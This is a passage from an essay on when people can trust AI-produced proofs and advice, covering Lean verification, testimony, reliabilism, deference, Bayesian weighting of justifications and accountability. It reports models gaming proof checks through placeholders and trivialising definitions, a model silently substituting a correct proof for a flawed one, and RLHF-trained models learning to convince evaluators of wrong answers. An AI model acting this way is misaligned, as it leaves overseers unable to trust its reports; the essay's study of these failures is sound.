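Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* gives the dates of OpenAI's proof and Lean check. It also reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine the proof but warned people not to treat their involvement as certification. Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that, days after the announcement, no person had fully analysed the material.

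Yet specialists were already relying on it. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow wrote that he hadn't verified the proof but that it was "safe to assume" the hypothesis was false. This was reasonable because Lean had accepted a proof, a rival company's model had found one too, and O'Donnell and Kintali had simplified the argument, which is hard to do without discovering which parts of it matter. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

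So the proof's status was uncertain only briefly, and the social process that followed served mainly to explain a result that hardly anyone doubted. That explanation still matters. Impagliazzo told reporters he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns of "odorless" proofs, which pass a formal check but offer much less insight than a good human proof of the same result.

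The refutation also shows why it is useful to state results conditionally. Hundreds of papers had proved that some problem is hard if the hypothesis is true. Those theorems are still valid, but they no longer give anyone a reason to think the problems are hard. Fortnow points out that the problems may be hard anyway, so in Pollock's terms the refutation undercuts that reason without rebutting the conclusion.

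### Who gets to look?

OpenAI handled another result that it announced on 26 October differently. The company said its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists assessed it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied, having checked that the Lean version matched the problem. They also said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

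The papers came out after about a month of secrecy. Peter Woit of Columbia University complains in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the secrecy left nobody able to challenge OpenAI's claims. Even OpenAI's own mathematics advisory panel opposed giving chosen individuals early access. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists the panel's concerns as unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection.

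These are failures to meet Longino's first and last conditions. Five careful physicists may well have reached the right verdict, but outsiders had to take it on trust, so they learned less from it than they would have from open criticism. The company had published 722 mathematical manuscripts openly on 6 October. According to thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, three were later withdrawn, all from the group without Lean proofs.

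### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which a person or a model writes a mathematical statement and its proof as code. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns this code into a complete derivation called a proof term, which a small program called the kernel then checks. For example, the kernel accepts a step that derives B from proofs of "A implies B" and A. If any step breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof.

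Machine checking works even on proofs too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude and announced in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean said it had run the checker and had full confidence in the proof.

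Lean's kernel certifies that the formal statement follows from the assumptions, so people have to check the statement and the assumptions themselves. Writing "sorry" in a proof makes Lean assume a result without proving it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 model-written proofs because they relied on a placeholder of this kind. Such placeholders are easy to search for, but a bad definition is harder to catch. Suppose a model has to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but it defines "prime" so that every whole number counts. The proof would be trivial, and Lean would accept it. In one 2026 project, 34 of 71 tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition.

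A valid certificate also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 when x is 0, although the expression equals 1. The model instead wrote a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might think the original argument was sound.

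They found subtler mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean result is weaker because it needs five. The theorem may still be true. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But readers can't use the Lean code to justify the steps in the paper.

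Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, but a mathematician can still compare a single theorem with its formal version. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) argues that people should concentrate on this comparison, because models will soon write far more proofs than anyone can read line by line. Reading the definitions and the final statement takes much less work than reading a million lines.

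OpenAI described part of its physics work as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the main theory of particles and forces. Woit objects that the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. A proof assistant's kernel could check every line of the mathematics, but people would still have to judge whether the description is fair.

The checker can also be wrong. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the famous Collatz conjecture. It argues that formal checking only hides our trust in the people who wrote the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. Formal checking does depend on these people, but others can test their work. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. These programs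 are also few and short, and many people have examined them, so trusting them is very different from trusting 17 million lines that nobody has read.

### Errors that a community missed

Machine checking has also shown how well the older social process worked. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote roughly 15,000 pages to prove that their list of these building blocks was complete. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), they announced success in 1983, but the proof had a gap that took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages to fill. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat this history as a case study in the roles of trust and consensus.

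In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof in Lean. Dozens of AI agents had written it in 24 days under the direction of Axiom's staff. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more serious, about one for every 440 pages.

The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem's 1986 proof used an assertion that has counterexamples. The theorem is true, but the community had accepted it for 40 years on the basis of a flawed proof. Axiom found another proof, working with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon.

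This fits Kripke's reply to the objection about mistaken communities. The group theorists were wrong by their own standards, and a counterexample was enough to show it. The case also suggests that a community's conclusions can be more reliable than its arguments, perhaps because people test a conclusion each time they use it. But that theorem was one of the most closely studied in mathematics. When Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath translated a widely cited 2006 physics paper into Lean, he found that the paper's theorem itself was false, because a condition it called sufficient for a stable solution wasn't, Newsbomb reports.

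### What if there is no checker?

The pharmacist in version B can't use Lean to check the adviser's claim. She could formalise the part of the argument that says the usual dose will leave too much of the antibiotic in the blood if another medicine slows its removal and the patient's kidneys are slightly weak. A checker could confirm that this follows from suitable assumptions about how the body removes the drug, but the interaction between the medicines would be one of those assumptions. To test it, someone would have to give volunteers the antibiotic with and without the other medicine and measure how much remains in their blood.

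A community of pharmacologists would then have to judge whether the study had enough volunteers and whether the result would hold for older patients with weaker kidneys. They could reasonably disagree even when all of them had seen the data, and a later study might change the verdict. Longino's conditions matter more here than in mathematics, because there is no proof-checking kernel to catch errors when critics are absent or ignored.

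An expert's approval can also mean very little if the expert was in a hurry. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions for testing AI models. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse compared the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published research and found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. The expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully. If the adviser had learned about its drug interaction from a source like this, the pharmacist would want to know whether anyone had examined the evidence or only found the claim plausible.

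### Can models be among the judges?

Language models already judge each other's moral arguments in research, and they could judge claims about drugs. According to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026), people can come to trust a formal definition by authority, when someone other than the author has reviewed it, or by reuse, when it keeps giving sensible results in new work. The paper calls relying on an AI reviewer a personal decision, but argues that models can strengthen trust by reuse because they are good at inventing tests that a wrong definition would fail.

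This suggests letting models criticise before letting them give verdicts. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies between the Navier-Stokes paper and its Lean version. In under four minutes it pointed to the mismatch between four and five derivatives and gave the relevant lines of code. They had told it that they suspected a problem in that part of the paper, which might have inclined it to agree, but this hardly matters because they could check the lines themselves. Longino's condition of equal authority is easiest to extend to machines when they raise objections, since people can judge an objection on its merits whoever or whatever raised it.

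A verdict is different because others are supposed to rely on it without repeating the work. Suppose a reviewer misses one error in ten. Three reviewers who make unrelated mistakes will all miss the same error one time in a thousand. Three copies of one model that overlook the same things will all miss it one time in ten, and so will a thousand copies. Their agreement would look like a consensus but would provide no more evidence than one copy's verdict.

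Kripke's puzzle arises again if a model has agreed with human referees about every proof short enough for them to read. Its record fits the rule "accept valid proofs", but also fits a rule that gives different results for longer proofs. Lean largely avoids this difficulty because people can read its kernel's rules, and the same rules apply to every step of a proof, however long. Nobody can yet read a language model's rules this way.

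For version B, the hospital could ask a model from another company to look for evidence against the drug interaction. If the model finds a study, the pharmacist can read and judge it herself. If it finds nothing, how much she learns depends on how often the model finds such studies when they exist.

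## When is it reasonable to believe a conclusion whose justification is unchecked?

Suppose the second model finds nothing against the drug interaction in version B, and the patient's next dose is due in an hour. The pharmacist can't wait for a clinical study, so she has to decide now how strongly to believe that the interaction is real.

She might have three grounds for believing the adviser's conclusion. The first is the argument itself. She can see why a drug that leaves the body slowly would build up, but this doesn't help much unless she has some reason to think the interaction exists. The second is the adviser's record. If it has usually been right about doses, it is probably right about this one, whether or not she reads its justification. The third is that it offered an argument at all. If the adviser tends to argue well when it is right and badly when it is wrong, a good argument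 is a sign that it is right, even to someone who can't check the premises.

These grounds are easy to confuse because following an argument can feel like checking it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses "Epistemia" to describe what happens when plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) surveys how we decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Part of the difficulty may be that a person who writes like a pharmacologist has usually studied pharmacology, whereas a model can write that way even when its facts are wrong.

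### The right to take someone's word

You ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. You have no evidence about whether she is honest. Graham (2016) uses this example in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* to introduce an old dispute. Followers of the philosopher Thomas Reid think you may simply believe her, while followers of David Hume think you first need evidence that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about.

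Tyler Burge sided with Reid in 1993. His Acceptance Principle holds that you may accept what someone presents to you as true if you understand it, unless you have stronger reasons not to. As Begby explains in a review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding*, hearers normally just believe what they hear, without using the principle as a premise. The principle describes their right to do so, which Burge calls an entitlement. Unlike Brandom's entitlement, which is a speaker's right to make a claim, Burge's is a right to believe something. A person can have it without being able to say why, as a small child does when she believes what she sees.

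The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* sets out his argument in three steps: speech and writing are signs of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and we can rely on rational sources to present the truth. Burge originally believed that a hearer's warrant could sometimes be independent of sense experience. He later decided this was a mistake, because she has to hear or read the words, but he kept the principle.

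The second and third steps are hard to apply to a language model. Until recently, nearly all intelligible writing came from people, so readers could safely treat it as a sign of a rational source. Philosophers dispute whether a model is such a source. Graham accepts the principle but doubts Burge has shown that it follows from the nature of reason. If it depends instead on facts about human social life, such as how often people tell each other the truth, we can't extend it to machines without knowing the corresponding facts about them.

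On Burge's account, as Graham presents it, taking people's word has to be reliable only in normal conditions, roughly those in which we developed our ability to understand speech. You can be entitled to believe a habitual liar if you have no reason to suspect him. So someone who mistook the adviser's message for a colleague's might be entitled to believe it. But the pharmacist knows that a machine wrote it, and if she also knows that such machines sometimes invent drug interactions, she has a reason not to accept this one from the message alone. Sparrow and Flenady would go further and deny that she has any testimony to accept until a person takes responsibility for it.

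Burge extended his principle to computers in 1998, in reply to Tymoczko's claim that the computer proof of the four-color theorem made mathematics partly empirical. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) explains why he thought Appel and Haken could accept their program's output by default. The program checked 1,834 arrangements of regions as a mathematician would, only faster, and at any moment they could have said which one it was checking and how. They relied on the program much as a mathematician relies on her memory of an earlier step. They didn't first have to prove that the computer was sound, but they would have lost their entitlement if they had learned it was faulty.

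Burge contrasted this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has often been right, his record, rather than his reasoning, gives us good evidence that he is right again. Duede and Davey think most language models are like the genius. They imagine a neural network that has never misclassified an arrangement and now approves all 1,834. Its verdict would be strong evidence for the theorem, but nobody could say how it had judged any arrangement. A proof checker can solve this problem for mathematics but not for drug interactions, so the pharmacist has to consider the adviser's record.

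### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, you can know there is a cup on the table without knowing how your eyes work.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this theory to computer simulations, focusing on processes that are "epistemically opaque". By their definition, quoted in Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), a process is opaque to someone if she can't access or survey all the steps of the justification. A weather simulation, for example, may perform more calculations than anyone could read in a lifetime. On their view, computational reliabilism, a forecaster can still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is reliable.

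Durán and Formanek (2018) describe four sources of evidence that a computer simulation is reliable. Developers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match observations. They can change its assumptions slightly and see whether the results stay similar. They can also consider how well similar simulations have worked and draw on the knowledge of the experts who build and use them. Durán (2025) extends this approach to machine learning and contrasts it with the more common demand that developers justify an algorithm's outputs by revealing its inner workings.

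For the hospital, this would mean testing the adviser on old cases with known outcomes and checking that trivial changes to a patient's record don't affect the dose. None of these tests requires the adviser's justification to be faithful, so even the adviser in version C might pass many of them.

A long-standing objection to reliabilism is that a process can be reliable even when the believer has no idea that it is. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Through this power, Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York. The belief is true, yet it seems irrational for him to hold it. A pharmacist who believed the adviser without knowing anything about its record would be in the same position, however good that record was.

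Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that if computational reliabilism is supposed to guide action, a responsible judgement of reliability must rest on justification available to the person making it. They don't expect her to gather all of it herself, because institutions can divide the work. This seems right. The hospital's testing team could examine the adviser and tell the pharmacist how often it is wrong about drug interactions. She would then have a reason that Norman lacks, although she still couldn't follow the adviser's computation.

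The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that rare but outrageous errors should reduce our confidence in an algorithm even if they are too few to affect its statistics. A hospital should not rely on an adviser that is right 999 times out of 1,000 and then recommends a hundred times the normal dose. Reliabilists could weight errors by seriousness, but they would then need to know which serious errors are possible. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) lists "error-related opacity" among three problems for the view. If nobody can see why the adviser went wrong before, it is hard to tell whether the present case is the kind it gets wrong.

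### Should a better adviser replace your own reasons?

Suppose the hospital has shown that the adviser is more reliable than its pharmacists. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers two views about what a pharmacist should then do. The first, "AI preemptionism", is that the adviser's output should replace her own reasons for and against the conclusion. The second, the "total evidence" view, is that she should weigh the output together with those reasons.

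The case for replacement is that mixing in a less reliable judgement tends to make the result worse. Suppose the only question is whether to lower the dose, the adviser is right 80% of the time and the pharmacist 70%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, they are both right in 56 and both wrong in 6. They disagree in the other 38, and the adviser is right in 24 of these. If the pharmacist always follows the adviser, she is right 80 times. If she follows her own judgement in a random half of the disagreements, she is right 75 times. She also risks counting the same fact twice by adding her own worry about the kidneys to a recommendation that already took them into account.

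The case for weighing is that her disagreements needn't be random. Suppose that in 8 of the 38 she knows something the adviser doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking the other medicine, and she is right in 6 of those 8. If she overrides the adviser only in those cases, she is right 84 times out of 100, more often than either would be alone. Researchers call this "complementarity". Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that a history of it is evidence that a person and a machine together form a reliable process. But they point out that it is hard to achieve in practice and that people can measure it only once they know the right answers. A team can also outperform both of its members and still make many mistakes.

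Lange prefers the total evidence view and makes three objections to replacement. First, even an authority can miss a reason that a layperson has, and a machine's impressive record may lead people to assume that its output reflects every relevant reason. Second, people can get stuck trusting a bad authority, and Lange thinks a bad machine authority is harder to notice because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. Third, someone who gives up her own reasons in favor of an unexplained output no longer understands why the conclusion is true.

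The last two objections apply less to chatbots, which hedge and offer reasons, than to systems that return a bare verdict. They still apply in part, because chatbots may not hedge where they are wrong, and the reasons they offer may not reflect how they reached their answers.

Lange would still have the pharmacist defer to a proven authority by default. She should withhold or reconsider her deference in four circumstances:

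- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the adviser.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors.
- An equally reliable person or machine disagrees.
- She has an independent reason that it plausibly didn't consider.

When none of these circumstances applies, Lange's pharmacist acts as a preemptionist would. A preemptionist could also accept the first three, because they all concern whether the adviser deserves its authority on this question. The two views disagree about the fourth. There the arithmetic favours Lange's view if the pharmacist can recognise when she knows something the adviser doesn't, but she loses the advantage if she is overconfident about this. Weighing also gives her a reason to keep exercising her own judgement, which Lange thinks would help experts retain their skills.

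In version B, the first circumstance may well apply. A hospital could have tested the adviser thoroughly on kidney function but hardly at all on rare interactions. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for an authority, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close.

### What a convincing justification is worth

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the adviser's justification should add to its record. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time. A convincing justification accompanies 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If J stands for seeing a convincing justification, then

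P(right | J) = P(J | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(J | right) × P(right) + P(J | wrong) × P(wrong)]

= (0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.72 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.86

So the justification raises the probability that the adviser is right from 80% to about 86%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right, along with some variations.

| What the pharmacist knows | Right answers that fit | Wrong answers that fit | Probability that the answer is right |
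|---|---|---|---|
| Only the adviser's record | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| It gave a convincing justification, as it does for 60% of wrong answers | 720 | 120 | 86% |
| It gave a convincing justification, as it does for 90% of wrong answers | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| It gave no convincing justification, in the 60% case | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| The answer passed a check that 90% of right and 10% of wrong answers pass | 720 | 20 | 97% |

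In the third row, the adviser argues equally well whether it is right or wrong, so its justification should not change the pharmacist's confidence, however clear, detailed and technically impressive it is. A justification should raise her confidence only to the extent that it accompanies wrong answers less often than right ones. The fourth row shows that a poor justification can be more informative than a good one. The adviser there usually argues well but can't this time, and its answer is no more likely to be right than a coin toss.

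A check is worth much more than a convincing justification because wrong answers rarely pass it. In version B, the check might be to look up the interaction in a database that pharmacologists maintain. The justification is still useful because she can use it to decide what to look for. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists "robust falsifiability" among the properties that AI systems need to deserve trust as sources of knowledge. A claim about a particular interaction is falsifiable because some possible evidence would show it to be false.

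The check also can't depend on how persuasive the justification is, since a colleague who only reads it could be misled in the same way.

Training can reduce the value of justifications without anyone noticing. If people reward a model for answers that convince them, it may learn to argue better for its wrong answers, moving from the second row of the table towards the third. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found signs of this. After training on human approval, models became better at convincing evaluators who had only a few minutes per question, but not better at the tasks. The evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and 18.3% on programming problems. Those models are old, but the incentive remains wherever people reward what they find convincing.

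Quattrociocchi and colleagues would probably expect the third row. They argue that a model produces true and false statements in the same way, by sampling likely words, and that nothing inside it separates the two. This is too strong as a general claim about current models, which have produced long proofs that a computer can check. But a model that can produce good arguments for true conclusions might also produce them for false ones. The hospital can test this without settling the theory. It can collect past recommendations, ask pharmacists to rate the justifications without knowing the outcomes, then compare the ratings with the outcomes.

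An adviser's record should be assessed separately for different kinds of question. An adviser could be right about 84% of routine doses but only 44% of doses that depend on unusual interactions. If a tenth of its recommendations involved unusual interactions, it would still be right 80% of the time overall. For those recommendations, a convincing justification would raise the probability of being right from 44% to only about 54%, assuming the figures of 90% and 60% still held. A pharmacist who started from the overall record would be much too confident in version B.

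Even if the probability is correct, her decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. At 86%, the odds are about six to one that the lower dose is right. If undertreating this patient's infection would be ten times as bad as letting some of the drug build up, she should keep the usual dose for now, even though she thinks the adviser is probably right.

### What justifications do to readers

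The calculation assumes that people notice whether a justification is any good. One experiment suggests that they sometimes respond merely to the form of a reason. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask people at a university photocopier whether she could use it first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a bare request and 94% agreed when she added that she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when she added "because I have to make copies", which added no information. When the favour was larger, 24% agreed with or without this empty reason, compared with 42% when she said she was in a rush.

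Langer and colleagues concluded that people often act without thinking when little is at stake. This finding is famous, but the evidence for it is thin. When the favour was small, 15 people heard the bare request and 15 heard the empty reason, and only five more people agreed in the second group. In 1985 Valerie Folkes reported that whether people granted even a small favour depended on whether the person asking could have controlled the reason she gave, which suggests that they were listening. Letting someone use a photocopier is also different from believing her. If the finding applies to the pharmacist at all, the larger favour is probably the better comparison, since a wrong dose could do serious harm.

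Early experiments with language models found that people struggled to judge a justification in isolation. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The responses came in 11 styles, including some with no explanation, some with an explanation before or after the headline, and some with an explanation the researchers had told the model to make false. When people rated each response by itself, they mostly said they trusted the assistant, and the style made no significant difference (p = 0.60). When they ranked responses side by side, they preferred those with explanations to one that only said the model had thought carefully, and they ranked the deliberately false explanations lower.

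The task was low-stakes and had no correct answer, and the researchers measured how much trust people reported, not how they acted. Still, the contrast matters for the pharmacist, who normally sees one recommendation with one justification. She might judge the recommendation better if she also asked the adviser for its best case against lowering the dose.

Kim and colleagues measured reliance more directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. This suggests people can use a justification to catch errors if it gives them something specific to check.

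*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how often readers catch an error in the reasoning itself, using 800 people and 400 moral scenarios, each made up of a picture and a short text. Each participant saw one scenario with a model's verdict and chain of thought. The researchers left some chains intact and altered others by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

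| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants flagged about two-thirds of the contradictions and inventions but missed most of the omissions, which were also the most common error found in the reasoning of six models. Some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating.

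We can put these figures into Bayes's rule. About 85% of readers found no error in intact reasoning, and about 61% found none in reasoning with a missing step. Suppose a chain of thought has an 80% chance of being intact and a 20% chance of missing a step. If a typical reader finds nothing wrong, the chance that it is intact rises only to about 85%. If the possible flaw is a contradiction instead of a missing step, the chance rises to about 92%. So a reader's finding nothing wrong is moderately good evidence against a contradiction but weak evidence that nothing is missing.

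Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, those who noticed the error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the rating for intact reasoning. Trust also correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Participants may have agreed because they saw nothing wrong, or looked harder for errors because they disagreed. These results therefore don't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless, and Park and colleagues don't claim that it does.

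The researchers did assign the tone of the reasoning at random, so its effect is easier to interpret. When the reasoning used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for wording such as "might" and "perhaps". Confident wording seems to have made people less likely to notice problems, but it had no significant effect on trust or agreement, so a pharmacist couldn't detect the effect by asking herself whether she trusted the adviser more than usual.

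Models that read the same chains had a similar weakness, catching 30% to 68% of the omissions. In a separate test of different instructions, asking specifically whether something was missing raised the detection rate to 90%, but half of the intact chains were then marked as failing too. A pharmacist who used a second model this way would catch more of the adviser's omissions, but she would also spend time looking for gaps that weren't there.

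## Do overseers need reasons, or is a good record enough?

A hospital could judge the adviser only by its results. Suppose the hospital tests it on 1,000 past cases and finds no dangerous recommendations. The chief pharmacist, who oversees the adviser, might then let it keep working as long as its record stays clean, without reading the reasons it gives.

A clean record shows less than it seems to about rare errors. If each recommendation has a probability p of being dangerous, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no dangerous ones in n cases is

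(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 1,000 clean cases, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in a thousand. If it follows 50,000 recommendations a year, up to 150 could still be dangerous. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean cases. It would also have to start again whenever the adviser's maker replaced the model.

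Reasons might help in cases the record doesn't cover, because one bad reason could reveal a fault before it harmed anyone. But this requires someone to give the reasons and someone else who can question them.

### Accountability to a forum

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information isn't enough, because there may be no particular forum examining it. Bovens includes possible consequences because without them an actor is only supplying information. The consequences needn't be punishments. An ombudsman, for example, often can't impose a penalty but can still get a wrong put right.

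Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Magna Carta. The 1215 charter provided for 25 barons, any four of whom could take a complaint to the king and demand redress. If he refused, the barons could use force. Kun complains that people often can't question today's AI, let alone sanction it, and wants a responsible party to answer the forum's questions about it.

The complaint about questioning applies less to chatbots, which reply to almost anything. The table shows how the actor's role might be divided between the dosing adviser and the people behind it.

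| Part of accountability | What the adviser can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explain and justify | Write a justification for a dose | Explain how they trained, tested and set up the adviser |
| Answer questions | Respond to objections about the patient | Say why they changed the model or kept using it |
| Accept judgement | Change its advice in that conversation | Correct, restrict or withdraw the adviser |
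| Face consequences | Nothing that is clearly bad for it | Pay damages, or lose a contract or a licence |

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) propose treating a model as a "proxy actor", whose written rationales a forum can examine even though the model isn't a legal person. They intend this as a method for auditors, not as a claim that models are moral agents. The method suits the first two rows, but the last two need people.

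### Does anyone have a right to an explanation?

The chief pharmacist can demand explanations because of her job. Philosophers have mostly discussed whether the people affected by a decision can demand them too. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that they can, because people have an interest in informed self-advocacy. They need to know how a system decides to pursue their goals within its rules and to challenge its mistakes. If the patient learns that his dose depends on creatinine, for example, he knows to mention that he takes creatine, a bodybuilding supplement that can raise the reading without harming the kidneys.

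Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases there is no such right. They consider a right to have a particular official decision explained, based on the idea that public decisions need reasons citizens can accept, and a right to have a whole automated system explained. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its supporters want. The hospital might protect the patient better by repeating every unusual blood test than by explaining every dose. Karlan and Kugelberg also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy.

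They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. Rarity alone doesn't rule out a right, since people have a right to appeal a conviction although most convictions are sound. Even if patients have no right to an explanation, an overseer may need the power to demand one in these rare cases.

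Cordasco and Véliz argue in a 2026 article that an explanation helps people defend their interests only if it is true and they can check it. Requiring such explanations makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before she can say why, and a hospital that let her act only on reasons others could verify would lose some of her skill. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanations, though legality, fairness or trust may require an explanation in some settings. Their objection has less force for the antibiotic, because pharmacists already know that kidney function matters and can measure it.

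In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose replacing the right to an explanation with a right to a justification. In their example, an algorithm has placed Tom low in the queue for a kidney. He needs normative reasons for his position, such as how urgently other patients need a transplant, and he can get these without anyone knowing what went on inside the algorithm. Knowing how an algorithm works also doesn't make it fair. If a perfectly transparent algorithm gave people with red sports cars a worse chance, understanding it would make Tom trust it less.

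They compare this with an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't look for her real motives. They make an exception when there is evidence that she took a bribe. By this standard, the advice in version C is acceptable, because weak kidneys justify a lower dose even though a doctor's remark produced the recommendation.

That may be all the patient needs. But an appeal court reviews one decision at a time, whereas the chief pharmacist has to predict thousands. Suppose a judge always ruled for whichever side her clerk preferred and wrote excellent reasons afterwards. An appeal court might uphold each ruling, but anyone supervising judges would want to know that the clerk's preference decided the cases.

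### Can an accurate adviser make decisions worse?

Defenders of opaque systems have a strong argument in medicine. If an opaque adviser makes 10 serious errors per 1,000 patients and an explainable one makes 20, choosing the explainable one harms 10 more patients in every 1,000. Doctors also prescribed many effective drugs before anyone knew how they worked.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter. He points out that a hospital's outcomes depend on its staff as well as its machines, and staff may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In one study he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

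People can also rely on a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applicants. Those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. So a hospital that bought a more accurate adviser might make worse decisions.

Buijsman adds that, to correct a mistaken decision, people need to know the reasons for it. A patient who accepts all the facts but thinks his doctor weighed them badly can't argue against her reasoning until he knows what it was. Engineers who know why a system failed have a better chance of fixing the fault without creating others.

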